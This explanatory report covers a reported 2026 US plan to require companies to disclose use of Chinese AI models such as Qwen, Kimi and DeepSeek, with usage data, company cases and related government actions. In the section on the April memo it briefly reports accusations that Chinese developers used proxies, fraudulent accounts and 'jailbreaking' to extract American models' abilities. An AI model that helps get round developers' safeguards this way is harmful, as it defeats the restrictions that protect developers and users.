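# The November 2026 US plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models

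## Chinese open-weight models and the American companies that use them

The plan, under discussion in the US government in late 2026, would require American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI models. Reuters revealed it in November in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which cited three model families as examples: Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and DeepSeek, from the company of the same name. The requirement would apply to the American users, not the Chinese developers. Most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so an American company can run one for years without paying the developer or sending it any data.

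### Weights and who holds them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone with the weights file and powerful enough hardware can run their own copy of the model.

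With a closed model, the developer keeps that file private. Customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets their software send requests to a model that someone else runs. The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic work this way. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the file online. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, distinguishes this from full open source, where the developer also releases the code and the training data. Most models called "open" are only open-weight, so a company can download, run and alter one but cannot look up what went into its training.

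Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. The developer can, however, change the terms for the next version. Some newer Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published on 20 November 2026. These users would have to identify themselves to the developer, which ordinary users of open weights do not have to do.

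### Three ways to use a Chinese model

The simplest way to use a Chinese model is through the developer's own API. A company opens an account with a developer such as DeepSeek and sends its requests to servers that the developer controls. The developer receives everything in those requests, including any customer data, and knows which account sent them. The House select committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The finding concerned only DeepSeek, and Alibaba and Moonshot may handle their traffic differently.

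A second option is to use an American host, a company that has downloaded the weights, runs them on its own machines and sells access. Fireworks AI and Amazon, through its Bedrock service, both do this. The customer's data goes only to the host, so the Chinese developer does not ordinarily see the requests or learn who sent them. The developer may still have a business relationship with the host. The brokerage CLSA sees sales through such partners as a promising source of income for Chinese laboratories, according to a note summarised in 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026). A developer with that kind of deal could presumably learn how much the host sells, but not to whom.

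Self-hosting separates a company from the model's developer most completely. The company downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, or on servers it rents from a provider of its choice, so no data reaches the developer. The developer can see only that the download count has risen. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the Reuters news agency, runs a retrained version of Qwen entirely inside its own infrastructure. The obstacle is hardware. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but the Kimi K2 generation needs specialised machines because it has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token.

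In practice the last two routes overlap, because a company can customise its own copy of a model and then pay an American provider to run it, roughly as Airbnb does. On either route the company uses a Chinese model and the model's developer may not know, which matters for the November plan.

### Altered copies

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to fit it to a task. For instance, a firm might train a model on past support calls so that it learns to summarise calls in the firm's own format. In a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), only 10 percent of AI developers fine-tuned models in 2026, up from 6 percent a year before, and nearly all of them relied on an outside partner.

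A derivative model is made by fine-tuning a model, merging two models, or altering one in some other way. People often publish derivatives under new names, and others build on those. Qwen has the largest family of derivatives. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main website for sharing models, counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba's own figure in August was above 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The numbers differ partly because of their dates and partly because there is no agreed rule for when a model still descends from Qwen.

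Distillation is a different technique with a confusingly similar result. The developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so it needs only the other model's answers, not its weights, and can distil even a closed model. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model by training smaller models on R1's reasoning. Luong lists Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 as the bases, so some models with DeepSeek's name are built on an American model. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods, though not necessarily illegal ones, to distil Anthropic's Fable into its newest model. Beijing rejects such claims as groundless.

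### The developers

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 came so close to American systems at such low cost that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's most used model in autumn 2026 is V4.1-Flash, which it updated in October.

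Alibaba is a far larger company with many other businesses. Its Qwen line has more than 460 open models, including very small ones and the current Qwen3.8 generation. Alibaba previewed the top version, Qwen3.8 Max, in July 2026.

Moonshot AI, in Beijing, released Kimi K3 the same month. Within days, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had moved much of his daily work to it from other models. Many American products are still built on the older K2.5, because companies do not automatically switch when a new version comes out.

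Several other Chinese companies, including Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax, publish strong models. Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which makes the GLM models, has the most awkward legal position. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom US exports need a licence.

### How far use has spread

Nobody counts American use of Chinese models directly. The available figures cover traffic on one marketplace, downloads from one website, or payments by a sample of companies. The leading Chinese developer depends on the measure, with DeepSeek first in traffic, Alibaba in downloads, and Moonshot in spending.

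The traffic figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Reuters reported that the three models that processed the most tokens there in October 2026 were all Chinese. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, up from about 7 trillion in a week a year earlier. Six of the top nine models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion.

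The ratio of almost six to one overstates the Chinese lead, though, because those nine models account for only about 62 percent of the week's traffic. CLSA estimates that leading Chinese models handled 65 percent of tokens in September and American ones 31 percent. American models still received 70 percent of spending on the platform, and Chinese ones, which cost far less per token, received 30 percent. Token volume is also a poor guide to the number of users. Menlo Ventures found that software agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, generate 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, so one automated job can use more tokens than many people typing questions.

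OpenRouter has users around the world, but some of its data covers only American companies. In July 2026 those companies sent about 58 percent of their tokens on the platform to Chinese models, up from less than 10 percent in early 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. This is probably the most relevant traffic figure for the November plan, but it excludes use through developers' own APIs, the large cloud platforms and self-hosted models. It would not count a retailer's use of Qwen on its own servers or a bank's use of Claude bought directly from Anthropic.

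Download counts capture some of the use that OpenRouter's data misses. According to the joint House report, Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on the leading model repository. That was the largest share of any country. The figure very likely comes from Hugging Face, which published the same number about its own site in March 2026. But the count is global, and it does not measure how much each model is used. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face logs requests for certain files and does not filter out automated systems or repeat visits. A test script that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it may add only one.

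Download counts also overstate the kind of dependence on Chinese AI that worries officials, because they include many small models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, compared with Kimi's trillion. Models that small are useful for search and document sorting, but they are not the ones officials are worried about. The counts may also understate the use of Chinese models. Hugging Face attributes a large part of all downloads to individuals and groups without a clear home country, and if it classifies models by uploader, a hobbyist's version of Qwen would not count as Chinese.

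Menlo Ventures estimated in November 2026 that Chinese models took 89 percent of what US enterprises spend on open models. Kimi had 61 percent, DeepSeek 15 percent and Qwen 3 percent, while Meta's Llama, the most popular Western family, had 7 percent. The estimate rests mainly on a September survey of 400 executives who decide on AI purchases. Open models account for a modest share of enterprise AI spending, since the same survey put 69 percent of the total with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Spending is also a poor measure of how widely companies use models that are free to download. Qwen had only 3 percent of the spending even though it is the most downloaded family in the world.

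Payment records from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, give the lowest numbers. Of Ramp's business customers that paid for any AI in July 2026, 6.1 percent paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Not all of them bought access to Chinese models, but Ramp's category would also miss companies that run the models on their own servers, and probably those that get GLM through their regular Amazon bill.

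These figures are compatible. A fairly small group of American companies pays specialist hosts for open models, mostly chooses Chinese ones, and runs a very large number of tokens through them. It is unknown how many more companies use Chinese models without any visible payment, and a disclosure rule would be most useful for finding that out.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The best evidence on individual companies comes from the House inquiry, which obtained documents and briefings from three of them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what the three companies told investigators.

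Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Chief executive Brian Chesky said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a remark that the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) gives as the main reason for the committees' interest. Airbnb described its use differently in November 2026, telling Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses a limited number of Chinese ones, all through approved American providers. Both statements could be accurate, since a couple of models can handle a lot of work, but the second, as Reuters quoted it, did not include a figure for "overwhelmingly".

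DoorDash, the food delivery company, came to the committees' attention through a post on X by its co-founder Andy Fang. The company routes some tasks in an internal system through Kimi. It also said that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. That threshold is low, for a minimum total of $125,000, so the list could include many small projects alongside a few important systems. Still, it shows how quickly one company can come to use many Chinese models when its engineers can download them freely.

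Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, and neither had paid one.

Anysphere is a different sort of user because it sells a product built on a Chinese model. The company, which SpaceX has since bought, makes Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, its own model for Cursor. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports Anysphere's claim that Composer 2 performs comparably to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which became public only after an outside developer identified the base model. A software firm that pays for Cursor may therefore be using a derivative of a Chinese model without having chosen one.

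## What the administration was reported to be considering

Everything publicly known about the November plan comes from one Reuters article, published on 18 November 2026. Reuters attributed its account to "three people" and did not name them or say where they worked. They could be officials who leaked the plan to build support for it, officials who leaked it to stop it, or outsiders who had heard about it. The article is decent evidence that officials discussed the plan, but weak evidence that they will go through with it.

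### What the three people said

According to the three people, the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, had discussed the plan. US companies would have to disclose their use of Chinese AI models on their own websites. Reuters did not mention any requirement to file with an agency or put a label inside the product. It gave Airbnb as an example of a company the plan would cover.

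The reported purpose was to discourage reliance on Chinese models without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Reuters also attributed this to the three people, though the wording may be its own. The aim is unusual for a disclosure rule. A food label is supposed to be useful whether or not the shopper buys the food, while the November plan, as reported, would work only if companies used fewer Chinese models.

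Reuters did not say who proposed the idea, when the discussions took place, or whether anyone had written it down. "Discussed" could describe a series of meetings between senior officials reviewing a draft, or a conversation between a few staff members.

### What Reuters inferred and what officials confirmed

Reuters used the phrase "name and shame" in quotation marks but did not attribute it to anyone. The phrase appears in a sentence about what the proposal shows of officials' thinking, so it is best read as Reuters' own interpretation. That interpretation is reasonable, since publicity is the only source of pressure in the plan as reported, but no official is on record as wanting to shame anyone. Reuters also judged that the plan was part of an emerging push against Chinese open-weight models, and that it would let officials keep to their general opposition to regulating AI.

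Officials did not confirm the report. The White House and the Treasury did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, and the article does not mention a separate reply from OSTP. Those who did respond were outside the administration and not in a position to confirm the plan. Airbnb described its own use of AI, the Chinese embassy objected to politicising technology, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the news.

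Earlier reporting supports the general direction of the Reuters article, but not the specific idea of a notice on company websites. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described attempts within the administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. A source close to the government also told Axios about public pressure campaigns against US companies that use Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The Treasury's involvement is unsurprising because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already taken part in a debate over harsher options, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times.

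### How the story changed as it spread

The plan was widely covered, but nearly all of the coverage repeats a Reuters article from 18 November. Newspapers and websites in India, Israel and Singapore republished the article, in some cases two days later, so the versions dated 20 November contain no new reporting.

Some outlets added details that were not in Reuters' quotes from the three people. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* says in its summary line that the plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. In the article itself, the sources give only Airbnb as an example, and DoorDash comes up only in connection with the House inquiry. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) wrote that the rules would directly affect Anysphere too. It wrote in its headline that the United States "will require" disclosure, but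 in the text only that the administration might. It also said that the "China hawks" Reuters mentioned were in the White House, which Reuters had not said.

The most significant addition comes from yam News' *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign coverage, which says the plan is meant to let customers, investors and policymakers see how far a company relies on Chinese AI. That is a more conventional reason for disclosure than the one Reuters gave, and officials may well offer it if they ever defend the plan in public. But yam News cites only other news outlets, and the explanation does not appear in the Reuters text, so for now it is best treated as a guess about the motive.

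### What was left open

Reuters reported that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support within the administration, or whether it would go through formal rulemaking if it moved forward. In a typical US rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version. Companies would see the exact wording months before they had to comply. Without that process, it is hard to say what "required" would mean. The administration might only ask companies to post a notice, or it might make posting one a condition of doing business with the government.

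Reuters did not report any of the following terms, and officials may not have settled them.

**Which companies would count.** "Companies such as Airbnb" could mean large companies, listed companies, companies that serve consumers, or any company that uses a Chinese model. A small start-up that uses a Chinese model in software it sells to hospitals would count only under the last definition. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover foreign companies such as Thomson Reuters, which uses Qwen and is Canadian but does a great deal of business in the United States, or whether American hosts such as Fireworks AI would have to post a notice about models they run for other companies.

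The reported plan covers companies, so government agencies would presumably be exempt. That would leave out a US government website that Reuters found in September was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

**Which uses would count.** A rule would probably need a threshold, since few customers would care that an engineer had tested Kimi, a Chinese model, for an afternoon. DoorDash gave House investigators a list of 25 model families, using a $5,000 cut-off that was its own definition of "non-trivial" use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The list might be much shorter with a $100,000 threshold, and with no threshold it would also include every model that an engineer had merely tried. A rule limited to models that customers interact with would produce a different list, and might leave out the internal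 system in which DoorDash uses Kimi.

A similar problem arises when a company uses a Chinese model through a supplier. Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi, so it could easily post a notice on its website. But thousands of other companies may pay for Cursor, and it is unclear from the reported plan whether each of them would also count as a user of Chinese AI.

**Whether derivatives would count.** The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) warn that companies can adapt and rename a model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Companies could therefore avoid a plan that covered only models still carrying a Chinese developer's name. But covering every descendant of a Chinese model would include products that have changed a great deal. Thomson Reuters, for example, says that it "substantially retrained" its version of Qwen to meet its own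 standards for accuracy and neutrality, and it might reasonably argue that the model is no longer Alibaba's.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built some of its small R1 models on Llama, an American model from Meta. Officials would have to decide whether the developer or the base model determines if a model is "Chinese". The Reuters article does not define the term.

Reuters did not mention a penalty for companies that failed to disclose, a deadline, or an agency that would check the notices. OSTP advises on and coordinates policy but does not police companies. The Treasury has enforcement staff, mainly for sanctions and financial crime, but its part in the discussions does not mean that it would run the scheme. Reuters did not name the Commerce Department among the bodies that had discussed the plan, though it might seem a more natural choice because it maintains the Entity List and reportedly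 drafted rules on Chinese open-source models as early as summer 2025.

Enforcement matters more here than for most disclosure rules, because a self-hosted model leaves little trace outside the company. If nobody checked, the public record would list the companies most willing to admit their use, and the others would appear to use no Chinese AI.

### What Airbnb might have to post

It is also unclear how much companies would have to disclose in a notice. The Reuters article says that Airbnb uses Qwen to power its customer service agent, then says that companies like Airbnb would have to post "that information". The phrase could mean the model's name and purpose, or only the fact that the company uses a Chinese model.

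The two notices below are illustrations. Neither Airbnb nor the government wrote them. A minimal notice might read:

> Airbnb uses one or more artificial intelligence models developed in China.

A detailed notice could draw on what Airbnb told the House investigators, as IANS and Bot Mutiny reported it:

Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. US-based providers run these models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and has paid none.

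The public would learn almost nothing new about Airbnb from the minimal notice, since the company had already said publicly that it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". The committee chairmen noted this in their letter to Airbnb, which the House Select Committee on China quotes in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*. The notice would reveal more about companies that have not disclosed their use of Chinese models, but it would not distinguish a company that runs one small Chinese model to sort documents from one that sends all its customers' messages to DeepSeek's servers.

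The detailed notice separates those cases and would probably alarm customers less. Unlike the one-line version, it gives a guest some reassurance by stating that the model runs on American servers and that Alibaba receives no money. This is in some tension with the plan's reported purpose. A single line is enough, and may even work better, if officials mainly want to make Chinese models embarrassing to use, but customers need the detail to judge the risk.

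Even the longer notice omits details that a customer might want to know, including the version of Qwen, the names of the American providers, the share of Airbnb's AI work that the Chinese models do, and which customer data they process. The House committees asked Airbnb and Anysphere about that data and about any communications with Chinese AI providers, according to Lung and Tarabay (2026), in *US House Probes Airbnb, Anysphere's Use of Chinese AI Models*. A rule modelled on the committees' questions would therefore require more disclosure than this notice. Companies would also need to update their disclosures regularly, because they can replace a model in an afternoon if no larger system depends on it.

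### The plan's status in early December

As of 6 December 2026, there appears to be no official statement about the plan, no published draft, and no later news report with its own sources. The joint House report came out two days after the Reuters article and covers many of the same topics, but it comes from two committee chairmen in Congress. Its proposals, which include an AI bill of materials (a list of the models and other components inside an AI product), therefore do not show what the Treasury or OSTP would want a company to post.

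Less than three weeks of silence is not strong evidence that officials have dropped the idea. The administration has kept other AI policies out of public view, including a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. In a lawsuit over that framework, the government said all 60 pages of records it found were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny. A draft of the November plan could likewise exist without anyone outside the government having seen it.

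## Why officials looked at disclosure instead of a ban

No official has defended the November plan in public, so this section infers the reasons for it from the Reuters article and the administration's earlier actions. By November 2026, officials had accused China's leading AI developers of copying American models and had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. They had done almost nothing about private companies, which could still use nearly any Chinese model.

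### The case for a notice

The best argument for disclosure is that companies would have less reason to break a disclosure rule than a ban, because they could comply and keep the model. A disclosure rule would be just as hard to police as a ban, since people have already downloaded the models. The government could probably stop a large host such as Amazon from offering Qwen, but it would have to inspect a company's servers or wait for a tip-off to learn that the company was running its own copy.

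Disclosure would also cost companies little, since a company that knows which models it runs could write a notice in an afternoon. A ban would force Airbnb to replace the version of Qwen behind its customer service assistant, test the replacement, and probably pay more for it. Under a disclosure rule, each company could decide whether the savings from a Chinese model were worth having to explain its use to customers, so a bank might drop the model while a game studio kept it. If officials later concluded that the risk was small, they could withdraw the rule, and fewer companies would have rebuilt products unnecessarily than under a ban.

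Disclosure is also politically easier than a ban for officials who want to avoid angering industry or Beijing. Alibaba and Moonshot would face no direct penalty, and American companies could keep using the models they rely on.

The idea that disclosure fits the administration's opposition to regulating AI is the weakest part of the case, because a compulsory notice is still regulation, if a light one. Officials have also been willing to go much further. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. Since the administration was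 willing to do this to an American company, opposition to intervention in principle does not explain its caution over Chinese models. A likelier explanation is that officials disagreed about how dangerous the Chinese models are, and a notice was mild enough for both camps to consider.

### Kratsios's memo in April

The first major step of 2026 concerned how Chinese developers make their models. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memo on distillation (listed as NSTM-4 in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). According to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026), Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to copy the abilities of American models.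 In a post on X, he said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxies and "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its developer's restrictions.

Kratsios did not name any companies in the memo, but Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Defense One (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look odd for a busy business customer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

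Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that, under the memo, OSTP would encourage American developers to share more information, help them detect the copying, and work with them on ways to hold the culprits to account. The State Department then asked diplomats in a cable to raise the issue with foreign governments. The cable named Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar.

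None of these measures applied to American companies that used the resulting models. But Kratsios claimed in the memo, as quoted by ASIS International, that distillation allows foreign developers to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". If that is right, distillation creates a safety problem for companies that use the copied models as well as a commercial problem for the American developers.

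### Options on the table in July

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July revived the argument about users. On 20 July, Axios described several measures that officials had considered over the previous year. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the Axios report.

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List. The list controls what Americans export to a company, but free weights are something Americans download from it, so ChinaTechNews probably overstates the effect when it writes that listing would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology without a licence. Z.ai is already on the list, and American companies can still get its GLM models through Amazon. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology and might frighten some of its American users, but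 it would not obviously stop anyone from running Kimi.

Officials had also discussed an executive order that would have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee that the models were secure and to accept liability if someone later compromised them. This could have come close to a ban for hosts such as Fireworks AI, since few companies would want to guarantee the security of a trillion-parameter model that another company trained. The order would have had less effect on companies that ran a model only for themselves, depending on how officials defined hosting.

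Commerce officials had circulated draft rules that would have used supply-chain security powers against Chinese open-source models. The proposals stalled because other officials worried about innovation and opposed more regulation. By July 2026, according to Axios' sources, several of those opponents had left and national security officials had gained influence. Even so, the remaining officials preferred to discourage use gradually through procurement policy, the threat of the Entity List and publicity about security risks, rather than formally ban the models. One source called this approach "slower and more durable". Another described raising awareness of the risks while helping American open models to grow. The November plan fits this approach well and may have come out of it.

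Opponents of a ban were also still objecting. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Yet Sacks accepts part of the case against the Chinese developers. In early 2025, as Trump's AI and crypto adviser, he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. That view is compatible with thinking that a ban on DeepSeek would mostly benefit OpenAI.

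The same month, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Reuters reported in November that officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company, which must exclude Z.ai's earlier listing and the limits on the government's own use of DeepSeek. Sanctions would target the developers, and whether they would also make it illegal to run a free copy of a model is a separate legal question. The threat may still have had some effect, since a company choosing a model for the next few years has to consider whether using it could become illegal.

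Blacklists also carry a risk of lawsuits. In July, while a court considered a request for an injunction, the Department of Defense (2026) gave its contracting officers special instructions on how to treat Alibaba under rules about Chinese military companies.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the distillation accusation in much more detail in a joint advisory, AA26-251A. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory as the government's fullest public account of the subject so far.

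The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The most serious allegations were against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, with lesser ones against Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun (RANE, 2026). MeriTalk lists variants of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but said it had become "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI (quoted in CyberScoop).

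The agencies presented the copying as fact but were more careful about Beijing's part in it. They wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). In the standard vocabulary of US intelligence analysis, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, though the agencies may have used the word more loosely in a public advisory. They also accused the Chinese government only of knowing about the copying, which is a weaker charge than ordering it.

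The volume the agencies gave, billions of tokens, does not establish their conclusion that distillation was the core of these companies' work. It is very little next to the trillions of tokens that OpenRouter alone handles every day. The copying may still have been important, because a small amount of good training data can matter a great deal. The agencies probably relied heavily on the American developers' own records, since those developers can see who is querying their closed models. The developers compete with the Chinese companies, so their records should be treated with some caution, but that does not make them wrong.

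In July, Axios' sources said one option was for the NSA and the White House's cyber office to warn businesses about the risks of using Chinese models. The September advisory instead warned American AI developers to protect their work, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reported. The advisory created no new duty for DoorDash, which runs Kimi.

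The government had already tried warning users about DeepSeek. In September 2025 a testing centre within the Commerce Department published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025). If officials hoped this would deter American companies from using Chinese models in general, the growth in those companies' OpenRouter traffic to such models suggests that it did not.

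### Removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

The only binding step of the year against the use of a Chinese model applied to the government itself. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already had. His order, Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, has a release date of 24 July, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until 20 October. Mullin issued the order under a 2018 law on the security of government technology purchases.

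The order covers both the DeepSeek app and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency cannot avoid it by buying an American product that contains DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny also reports that agencies could apply for an exception within 60 days if they had a "compelling justification", such as a mission that depended on the product, and that CISA would decide. It is unclear when the 60 days began. If they ran from 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order.

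The reasons DHS gave mostly concern DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, and Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems, so a federal employee's prompts could end up with Chinese intelligence. These are good reasons not to use the app, but they have little bearing on a copy that an American company runs on American servers. DHS also said that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which would matter wherever a model ran. But that claim is much more tentative, and officials would need firmer grounds to justify banning private use.

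The order does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Federal contractors are a partial exception. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), an order under the same law against the software company Acronis applied to intelligence agencies and the contractors that supported them. If the DeepSeek order works similarly, a firm that sells a DeepSeek-based search tool to the Department of Agriculture would have to rebuild the tool or lose the sale, but it could still sell the same tool to a bank.

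The order also excludes the agencies' national security systems. In December 2025, Congress had already addressed some of these systems in section 6604 of the annual defence act. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* classifies that section too as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies.

The order also covers only DeepSeek, so it does not stop a civilian agency from using Qwen or Kimi. In the Select Committee on the CCP's press release *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the order and said that a bill of his would extend the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries.

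### Trump's meetings with Xi

Throughout this period, Trump was trying to manage relations with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Kratsios issued his memo in April, the month before Trump was due to visit Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Chan suggested at the time that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before the visit.

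A ban on China's best-known models would have put talks between the United States and China on AI at risk. After Xi visited the White House on 24 September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, the same month Reuters revealed the disclosure plan. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

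The meetings did not stop officials from criticising Chinese companies. The NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory only 16 days before Xi arrived. The meetings may have had more influence on penalties. The DeepSeek order was published nearly three months after the date on it, and almost four weeks after the visit. Officials may have wanted to avoid an awkward headline before Xi's arrival, or the paperwork may have been slow, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

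Requiring disclosure instead of a ban might not spare the administration much criticism from Beijing. When DHS published the DeepSeek order, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "politicizing technology and trade issues" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. The Chinese embassy responded to the November plan in almost the same words, even though the plan would not restrict any Chinese product. The diplomatic argument for disclosure therefore depends on whether Beijing would retaliate less against it than against a ban, which seems likely but is untested.

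But Reuters also reported renewed calls in Washington for a tougher line on China, partly because smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China had gone unpunished. A disclosure rule would let the administration respond to those calls with little harm to relations with China.

### Qwen on the Federal Register website

Eight days after the September advisory accused Alibaba of copying American models, the Federal Register's website was offering a search tool that ran on Alibaba's Qwen. Visitors could use it to search public comments on proposed regulations. The National Archives runs the site, according to *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne.

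The tool disappeared the same day, Wednesday 16 September, at about the time posts about it began appearing on social media. Reuters established this from screenshots and an archived copy of the site's code, according to 凤凰网's technology channel. It is unclear when the tool went live or whose servers it used. Neither the National Archives nor the White House responded to requests for comment.

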